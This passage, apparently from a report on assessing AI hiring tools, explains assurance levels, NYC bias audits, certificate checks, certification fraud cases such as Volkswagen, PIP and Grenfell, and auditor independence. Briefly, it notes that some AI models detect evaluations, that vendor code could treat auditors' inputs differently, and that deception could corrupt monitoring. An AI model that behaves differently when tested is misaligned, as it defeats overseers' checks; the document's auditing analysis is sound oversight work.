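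Suppose Tarnbrook claims that recruiters could override any of Rank's recommendations throughout 2026. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the product manager, read the list of software changes and watch one override. For reasonable assurance, she might also test 60 overrides spread across the year's versions. If one override in twenty failed, she would have only about a 5% chance of seeing all 60 succeed (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, because she would probably miss a failure that affected one override in a thousand.

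SOC 2 examinations give reasonable assurance. ISO 42001 certifiers don't normally use the terms "reasonable assurance" or "limited assurance", and "independently verified" on a website could mean either level or neither. The level of assurance also applies only to the stated claim, so reasonable assurance about passwords is not evidence that the vendor's AI product is fair.

### Checking that a certificate is genuine

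A buyer can authenticate an ISO 42001 certificate in under an hour. The first step is to read the scope statement, which should give the certified company's legal name, its sites and the activities covered. If Tarnbrook's certificate covers "customer support for AI products, Dublin", the certifier may not have audited the team that builds Rank. The buyer should also note the edition of the standard, the issue and expiry dates, and the version of the statement of applicability.

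The accreditation mark names the body that accredited the certifier, such as DAkkS in Germany, and usually carries a number. National accreditation bodies publish directories where the buyer can look up what the certifier may certify. Accreditation for ISO 27001, the information security standard, doesn't extend to ISO 42001. The buyer should also check that the accreditation body belongs to the international recognition arrangement, because anyone can set up a company with "accreditation" in its name and design a logo.

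The buyer can search for the certificate number in the certifier's register or in IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates. A register can show that the certifier has suspended or withdrawn a certificate whose PDF still looks valid. It's safer to find the certifier's website independently than to follow a link or QR code on the document, since a forged certificate could lead to a fake site. International databases can be incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to contact the certifier.

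SOC 2 reports have no equivalent public register. The buyer can check the accounting firm's licence with the state that issued it and ask the firm to confirm that it wrote the report.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's law on hiring tools has produced the most public evidence on the effects of compulsory AI audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who may go beyond the required tests.

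The city's rules (AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*) require an audit to report at least the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but they set no pass mark. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their group is unknown. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why.

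Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. Tarnbrook may commission the audit, but DCWP holds the employer responsible for ensuring it is done. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in Tarnbrook or the employer.

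The rules let the auditor make many of the decisions that determine an audit's quality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, lists among these decisions how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit should normally use historical data from real applicants. If there is too little for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, but DCWP has not set a standard for significance or requirements for creating test data.

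Auditors can also pool data from several employers and different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing a ratio for the whole pool from the ratios for each position. An invented example shows how much this can hide:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
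| Driving jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 1.00 |

Women are selected at a much lower rate than men for both jobs, but the pooled rates are exactly equal because most women applied for the job with the higher selection rate. An auditor could publish only the bottom row for sex and still follow the city's example.

### What employers published

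*Null Compliance* examined how many employers had published audit reports and the notices that tell applicants about the tool. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

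These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because an employer might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. The law applies only if the tool's output "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, which the rules define as relying on the output alone, weighting it more than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same version of Rank, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Outsiders can't see the weighting, so the public can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or was never required. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 replied that the law didn't apply to them.

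Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold below which US agencies, under their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, treat a difference as evidence of adverse impact. But employers had a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio on a public website could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while failing to post an audit risked a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

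Interviews with people in the field support the suspicion that employers publish audits selectively. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. *Null Compliance*, which describes *Auditing Work* as a companion study, reports that people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

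The tools looked worse in a larger collection of audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit reports many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. The low ratios appeared only when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and not when they compared men and women alone.

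The quality of the audits was a bigger problem than the ratios. Some test data consisted of randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which revealed nothing about the tool. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparator. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

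Some demographic data was missing in 83% of the audits. The city doesn't let auditors fill such gaps by inferring people's race or sex, so they leave those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing people belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + missing)

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

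In the earlier example, Rank selected 96 of 400 women and 150 of 500 men, an impact ratio of 0.80. If another 100 applicants, all women, hadn't stated their sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 96 ÷ 500 to 196 ÷ 500. With the men's rate still at 30%, the ratio could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.31. Across the real audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

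### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's (DCWP) enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same ones and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not legal findings, but the gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers missed a good deal.

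DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff tested this route by calling 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The low number was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that DCWP didn't check whether its intake process worked, and made little use of the city technology office that had agreed to help it evaluate tools.

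DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to handle complaints better and to hold interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. In its November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained money and staff. But DCWP enforces many consumer and labour laws, and hiring tools may not be a priority. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

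The logistics company can use the tables in Rank's bias audit to check the age and source of the data, how many applicants are missing, and whether any of the jobs resemble its own. The existence of an audit is weak evidence of compliance, even if DCWP has never objected to it.

### AI Assurance Levels

None of these documents comes with a common scale for how hard the assessor looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose one for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Tarnbrook isn't such a company, but it may rent its language model from one. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

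| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, staff interviews, samples of training data | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
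| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor working at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) takes most of what the company states on trust, while an auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The upper levels also account for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

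They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and they called both dates uncertain. To rule out a hidden model, auditors must match all of the developer's computing power to known training runs, which nobody can yet do reliably. At AAL-4 they would also need hardware that can prove what it has run, and would have to test some of it destructively for tampering. Continuous assurance requires agreement on how large a change to a model should cancel an earlier conclusion, which the field does not have. The organisational requirements for AAL-3 include several accredited auditors working for years, a source of payment other than the audited company, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports.

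Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more demand for audits, but their own cost estimates are a reason not to apply the scale to every product. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A small vendor of hiring software could hardly afford that for each major release. A buyer of Rank can still borrow the scale's practice of asking what a report's author accepted without checking.

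### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

A certificate's value depends more on the share of noncompliant products that pass than on the share of compliant ones that do. Suppose the logistics company thinks there is a 70% chance that Rank meets the Act's logging requirements. Tarnbrook then shows it a certificate for those requirements from a certifier that passes 95% of compliant products.

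If the company is 70% confident that Rank complies, it would expect 700 of 1,000 similar products to comply. A lenient certifier that passes 95% of compliant products and 60% of noncompliant ones would certify 665 of those 700 and 180 of the other 300. Of the 845 certified products, 665 comply, or about 79%, so the certificate raises the company's confidence by only nine percentage points.

If a stricter certifier passes only 10% of the non-compliant products, 30 of them get the certificate. Now 665 of 695 certified products comply, or about 96%. The general formula, with *f* for the share of non-compliant products that pass, is:

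probability of compliance = (0.95 × 0.70) ÷ (0.95 × 0.70 + *f* × 0.30)

The same reasoning applies to the reviews in New York. Suppose that the Comptroller's 17 potential problems were real violations at 17 different companies, and that DCWP caught one of them and wrongly accused nobody. It would then have passed 16 of the 17 violators, or 94%. A buyer who was 70% confident that a vendor complied would be about 71% confident after learning that DCWP had found no fault.

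Certifiers don't usually publish the share of non-compliant products they pass, so a buyer has to rely on indirect evidence. It could ask Tarnbrook for the list of faults the certifier found and what Tarnbrook changed as a result. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because vendors often correct faults before the certifier decides. But if the certifier found nothing to correct in a complicated product, the buyer should suspect that the inspection wasn't thorough.

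A certificate is weaker evidence of compliance if the vendor could try several certifiers, even strict ones. If a vendor can try three certifiers that each pass 10% of non-compliant products, and their errors are independent, about 27% of such products will get at least one certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate but not the failed attempts should then be about 90% confident that the product complies, rather than the 96% that a single attempt would justify. Two certificates for the same product may also be little better than one if both certifiers relied on the same documents from Tarnbrook.

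The calculation also has to address the buyer's specific question. A company can run an orderly management system about as easily whether or not its tools disadvantage women. If companies with and without such tools obtain ISO 42001 certificates at nearly the same rate, Tarnbrook's certificate should barely change the logistics company's estimate of whether Rank is fair.

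## Certification fraud in other industries

When the logistics company relies on one of Tarnbrook's certificates, it reasons that an outside body certified the product, so the product probably complies. The inference depends on five premises:

1. The certificate is genuine.
2. Its scope covers the product.
3. The assessor saw the product that the vendor sells.
4. The assessor could recognise a failure.
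5. The assessor would have reported one.

A buyer who is 95% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If one is false, the product can still comply, but the certificate is a poor reason to believe that it does. Other industries have certified products for much longer than the AI industry, and each premise has proved false there at least once.

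### Forged certificates for masks

In the spring of 2020, European hospitals were buying masks from suppliers they had never dealt with, and many of the certificates that came with the masks were worthless. The European Safety Federation, a trade association for protective equipment, published examples. Some were forgeries that used the names of real notified bodies. Others were "voluntary" documents that looked like EU certificates, issued by real certification companies that had no authority to assess masks.

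Buyers, authorities and certifiers discovered these documents by comparing them with official records. A notified body has to assess a filtering mask before it goes on sale in the EU, and anyone can look up the body's four-digit number in the NANDO database to see whether it may assess protective equipment. This check exposes a certifier without authority but not a forger who has copied a genuine number, so a careful buyer also had to ask the notified body whether it had issued the certificate.

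Because hospitals were running out of protective equipment, the European Commission recommended in March 2020 that authorities let some of it onto the market before its assessment was complete. In April the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed hospitals to use some Chinese respirators based on test reports from outside laboratories. Government scientists then tested samples, and many filtered far less than the 95% of particles they were supposed to stop. In May the FDA stopped accepting those reports on their own and cut its list of permitted manufacturers from about 80 to 14.

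The reports may have been genuine despite the poor results, because a manufacturer could have sent good masks to an honest laboratory and bad ones to the hospitals. A buyer who confirms that a certificate is genuine has ruled out only forgery, the easiest kind of fraud.

### A fire test of a different wall

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through recently installed cladding and insulation. A public inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024, uncovered most of the deception about certificates by obtaining the manufacturers' emails and test records.

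One of the products was K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan, although the tower contained only a small amount of it. Britain's large-scale fire test burns a mock-up of an entire outside wall, so the result applies only to that combination of materials. Kingspan passed such a test in 2005 with a wall unlike a typical building's, then marketed K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general. In 2006 it changed the board's composition without telling customers and continued to rely on the 2005 result. Walls containing the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept selling it.

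The 2005 test did use a wall containing K15, but its scope did not cover what customers were buying. The tested wall differed from the ones they were buying, and after 2006 the board did too. Tarnbrook would make the same error if it advertised Rank 5.0 with a bias audit of Rank 4.2, or used an audit of warehouse applicants to sell the product to hospitals.

A certificate's scope can also mislead buyers when it names the right product. Arconic made Grenfell Tower's cladding panels, which came as flat sheets riveted to a wall or as "cassettes" with folded edges that hang from rails. The cassettes burned much more fiercely. According to the inquiry, Arconic concealed this from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products. The BBA's 2008 certificate covered both forms without distinguishing their fire performance. A buyer who checked the scope statement would have found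 cassettes in it, and would have needed the test reports to learn that the favourable results were for the riveted form.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall in England. The inquiry addressed certificates more directly, recommending that a public regulator issue them with copies of all the supporting test results, and that manufacturers give that regulator a product's full testing history. That history would include failed tests, which are usually missing from the documents a vendor sends to a buyer.

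### The gel that the auditors never saw

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. The approved design used a medical gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a different, undeclared gel. According to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach.

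France's health products agency inspected PIP's breast implant factory in March 2010 and found that the company was using a gel other than the approved one. The authorities advised women to have the implants removed because the shells could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud. Because PIP was insolvent, women and distributors sued the certifier.

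Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices required. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges accepted that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients but let national law decide when patients could claim damages. Palmer and Campbell (2017) observe in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* that this sent the question of direct liability back to the national courts.

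Under the ruling, an assessor that doesn't look at the records may never see the evidence that would oblige it to look. In France, the main dispute was over how much TÜV's auditors had already looked at. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out the facts. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted purchases of the undeclared gel from its computer records but didn't falsify the entries for Nusil. The auditors had inspected the purchasing department, and in the criminal investigation they described checks on raw materials as one of the first steps in such an audit.

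TÜV argued that comparing gel with implants was complex. Its auditors would have had to separate one gel from many other materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock. TÜV said they had no reason to do this without a prior sign of trouble. The judges considered the mismatch itself an obvious sign that justified an unannounced visit. They reasoned that such a visit would have worked because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much it had delivered.

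PIP's production for a year without any gel purchases weakens the argument about complexity. It is much harder to explain than a 20% shortfall in purchases, which stock or waste might have explained.

The compensation is less settled than the finding of fault. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), a regional appeal court, held TÜV liable for missing the discrepancy. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. Two years later, lawyers for another group of 13 victims announced awards of between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties but annulled the 2021 order to pay, because the appeal court had contradicted itself. It had held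 TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors couldn't have noticed the missing purchases before their visit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the case to a court in Lyon to reconsider the compensation.

TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, and describes its role as checking procedures, not testing finished products. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* says German courts have dismissed the last claim against the company. The French criminal and civil rulings are compatible, because a certifier can be both a victim of fraud and at fault for missing it.

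The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 imposes duties that the Court of Justice couldn't find in the old directive. Notified bodies must now make unannounced audits at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. An assessor could make a similar comparison at Tarnbrook. If Rank scored 900,000 applications in a month, but the AI lab's invoices show only 40,000 calls to the model named in the technical documentation, another model probably scored the rest.

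### Cars that recognised the test

From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. Volkswagen gave its assessors the real car, and the software identified the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the journey. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers to a fixed schedule and nobody needs to steer it. When the software recognised these conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

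Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in the United States in ordinary driving. They drove three cars with portable measuring equipment connected to the exhaust pipes. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, whereas a BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by California's regulator.

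The BMW's success showed that a diesel could meet the limit in normal traffic. If all three cars had failed, the likely explanation would have been that road driving is harder than the laboratory schedule. The road measurements still didn't show why the other two failed. After the researchers published in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year and carried out a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators had kept testing and threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

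The EU had already been preparing a road test, and from September 2017 new types of car had to pass one. Since 2020, national authorities must also test cars already in use, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers. These changes make a defeat device less useful, because the software now has to distinguish an official road test from ordinary driving.

The same weakness affects any test that a product can recognise, and some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated. Tarnbrook wouldn't need such a model. If its auditor always used the same account, or sent 5,000 applications in one afternoon, a few lines of ordinary code could apply different scoring rules to the auditor's applications.

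### A surgical mesh from a fruit bag

An assessor can see the real product and still fail to recognise that it is bad. Jet Schouten, a Dutch television journalist, presented the netting from a bag of mandarins to notified bodies as a surgical mesh for women with pelvic organ prolapse. She included a file of supporting documents and obtained encouraging assessments. Her experiment became part of the Implant Files, a series of reports on medical devices published in 2018. The series involved 250 journalists from 59 European media outlets, according to *Scandale des implants* (Wery, 2018).

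No notified body certified the netting, and some might have rejected it later, after examining a sample or trying to audit the factory, which didn't exist. The experiment is weaker evidence than a certificate would have been. But a mesh made from fruit packaging should fail the first serious review, and the assessors were apparently reviewing the file. They may also have treated the applicant as a future customer.

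The EU had already adopted its new Medical Device Regulation when the Implant Files appeared. The regulation, which began to apply in 2021, puts surgical meshes in the highest risk class, requires more clinical evidence for implants, and lets panels of independent experts review a notified body's judgment of that evidence. The expert panels address the fourth premise because they add people who can recognize a bad implant.

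Assessors of AI products have another reason not to judge a product by its documentation. Tarnbrook could use a language model to write two hundred pages of plausible technical documentation in an afternoon, including a risk register, test plans and minutes of meetings. Good documentation used to be weak evidence of effort, because somebody had to write it. To find out whether Rank works, an assessor will have to test it on some applications.

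### Assessors who leave things out

The Grenfell inquiry also found an assessor that knew about a problem and didn't report it. Most of the tower's insulation was RS5000, made by Celotex. A wall containing the product failed the large-scale fire test in early 2014. For the second attempt, in May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, issued a report that didn't mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that the BRE had been complicit in a dishonest scheme.

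The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also severely criticised the organisations that certified the products. It found that the British Board of Agrément (BBA) was incompetent and had an ingrained willingness to accommodate its customers. This can happen without bribery or conspiracy, because relying on manufacturers for income gives a certifier a reason to accept a vague answer or let the manufacturer suggest some wording. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more accurately when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

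A current dispute concerns SOC 2, the accountants' report that Tarnbrook also sent to the logistics company. Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies pass audits. In December 2025 someone emailed hundreds of its customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to anyone on the internet. The following March, an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver published an analysis of the files, *Delve* (2026), which accused the company of fraud.

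The leaked set contains 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. DeepDelver searched them for a sentence about security software from the section that is supposed to describe the individual company, and found it in 493. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* calls those 493 reports "near-identical", which is a stronger claim than that they share one sentence. Shared wording isn't damning by itself, because companies that use the same software may adopt the same policies and describe them in the same words.

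The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type 2 reports in the set, which cover several months each, the auditor concluded that the control for changes to key staff couldn't be tested because no significant changes had occurred. If only 2% of companies made such a change during the period, the chance that none of 259 independent companies did so would be about 0.5% (0.98²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.005). If 10% did, the chance would be about one in 700 billion. According to the reports, no customer had left any of the companies either. In every report, the auditor also concluded that a control requiring insurance against cyberattacks couldn't be tested because there had been no attacks, although an auditor could have tested it by asking to see the policy.

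Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and favourable opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its business. One had strings of random letters where the company's name should be. The files therefore show that somebody prepared conclusions in advance from a template, but not whether the accountants examined the evidence and corrected any errors before signing. DeepDelver replies that several customers' published reports are the same as the drafts apart from the signature, which suggests that the accountants corrected nothing in those cases.

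DeepDelver also makes accusations that go beyond the files: that Delve gave customers invented minutes of board meetings, that audit firms signed whatever they received, and that Delve's leaders knew. DeepDelver supports the claim about the minutes with screenshots and personal experience of the product, and admits that their own company accepted false policies and kept quiet about them to win contracts. This admission makes the account more candid, but it also shows that DeepDelver has a reason to blame Delve. The accountants' working papers would be better evidence for the claim about audit firms, since they should record who examined what and when.

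Delve denies the accusations. Its chief executive told customers that the December email contained "falsified claims", that the exposed files were drafts, and that their audit reports were valid. The business magazine Inc. reports that the company later attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, and that several customers have announced moves to competitors. Delve has also lost the backing of Y Combinator, the start-up programme it had attended. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief operating officer as saying that the two "have parted ways".

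The legal position remains uncertain. WeMoral mentions a class action, but that report is unconfirmed, and a lawsuit would contain allegations, not findings. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the customers that relied on them may be liable. The affair exposed no obvious gap in the profession's rules, which already require accountants to be independent and to reach their own conclusions. If the allegations are true, the rules failed because nobody enforced them before a spreadsheet leaked.

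The logistics company could apply DeepDelver's method by comparing Tarnbrook's SOC 2 report with those it probably has from other suppliers. Similar descriptions of controls would be normal, but identical test results with the same word missing would be a reason to call the accountants.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Software has an advantage over implants and insulation because its copies are identical. An assessor who tests one copy of Rank 4.2 has tested every copy, whereas testing ten implants reveals only a little about the next ten thousand, because the factory could change the gel. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, would let a buyer confirm that its copy matches the one the assessor tested. This check would prevent PIP's kind of fraud, in which the product sold differs from the one assessed.

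The logistics company can't make it, because the company never receives a copy of Rank, which runs partly on Tarnbrook's servers and partly on the AI lab's. The company sees only a web page of scores. Even if the program were identical for every customer, Tarnbrook could give each one different settings or different instructions to the language model, which also affect the scores. Identical copies help only if someone can establish which copy is running.

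Software also changes after certification far more easily than a physical product. Kingspan had to alter a factory process to make its new board, and the boards already on buildings stayed as they were. Tarnbrook can replace Rank for all its customers overnight, including those who bought it because of a certificate for the old version. Even an honest update can make the certificate irrelevant. Unannounced visits every five years, the remedy adopted after PIP, would be far too infrequent for a product with monthly releases.

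However, AI products are easier to repair because they can be changed quickly. Volkswagen needed years to recall its cars, and removing cladding from a tower can also take years. If an auditor found that Rank scored women unfairly, Tarnbrook could withdraw the faulty version from every customer the same day. A quick withdrawal reduces the harm from a mistaken certificate, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

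In several of these cases, physical evidence made the problem easier to notice. The West Virginia researchers could drive a Volkswagen without the company's permission and compare its measured emissions with a legal limit in grams per mile. The fire at Grenfell Tower was visible to the public. By contrast, an unfair ranking leaves no visible damage, Tarnbrook can refuse to sell an account to a researcher, and the AI Act gives no figure for acceptable accuracy. All five premises could be false of an AI product for years while its customers remained satisfied.

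## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor that finds a fault in Rank has to decide whether to report it, and Tarnbrook may be able to make honesty expensive. The word "independently" on Tarnbrook's website rules out little more than an audit by Tarnbrook's own staff. How free the auditor really was depends on five parts of the arrangement:

1. who chooses the assessor
2. who pays
3. who sets the scope
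4. who may edit the report or stop its publication
5. who checks the assessor's work

In a private audit, Tarnbrook could hire an auditor known for mild reports and hold back half the fee until it had seen the draft. It could leave its newest customers out of the scope, or strike out the ratio for Asian women as confidential. If nobody repeats the auditor's calculations, the auditor can save a week by not doing them. The logistics company can learn a good deal from the engagement letter, which is the contract between Tarnbrook and its auditor. The letter should set out the scope, what the fee depends on and who sees drafts.

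Independence is separate from competence and access. A statistician with no connection to Tarnbrook is independent, but if she has never tested hiring software, she may not think to check whether the test data overlaps with the training data. Tarnbrook's lead engineer has the skill and can see everything, but he has good reasons to keep quiet. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists expertise and independence as separate needs. To count as independent, evaluators must hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

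In some fields, even an assessor with no conflicts of interest would struggle to give a reliable answer. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, but was writing in a personal capacity. Hiring tools are easier to assess, since an impact ratio is simple arithmetic once the data is in order.

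### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and sends the report to the plant and the regulator.

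Existing safeguards limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors, plants and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

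Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
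- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. Half of these "backchecks" took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

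Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare reported and repeated readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the backcheck reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low figure. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the average gap between auditors' readings and the backchecks shrank by 50% to 70%.

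About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, since those plants could now expect auditors to expose them.

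In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully about plants assigned to them than about plants that had hired them, so the result doesn't depend on the new rules having attracted more honest people.

Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have cut their pollution for the auditor's visit, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory, and polluted normally when the colleges arrived. But because both had this opportunity, it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller in one group.

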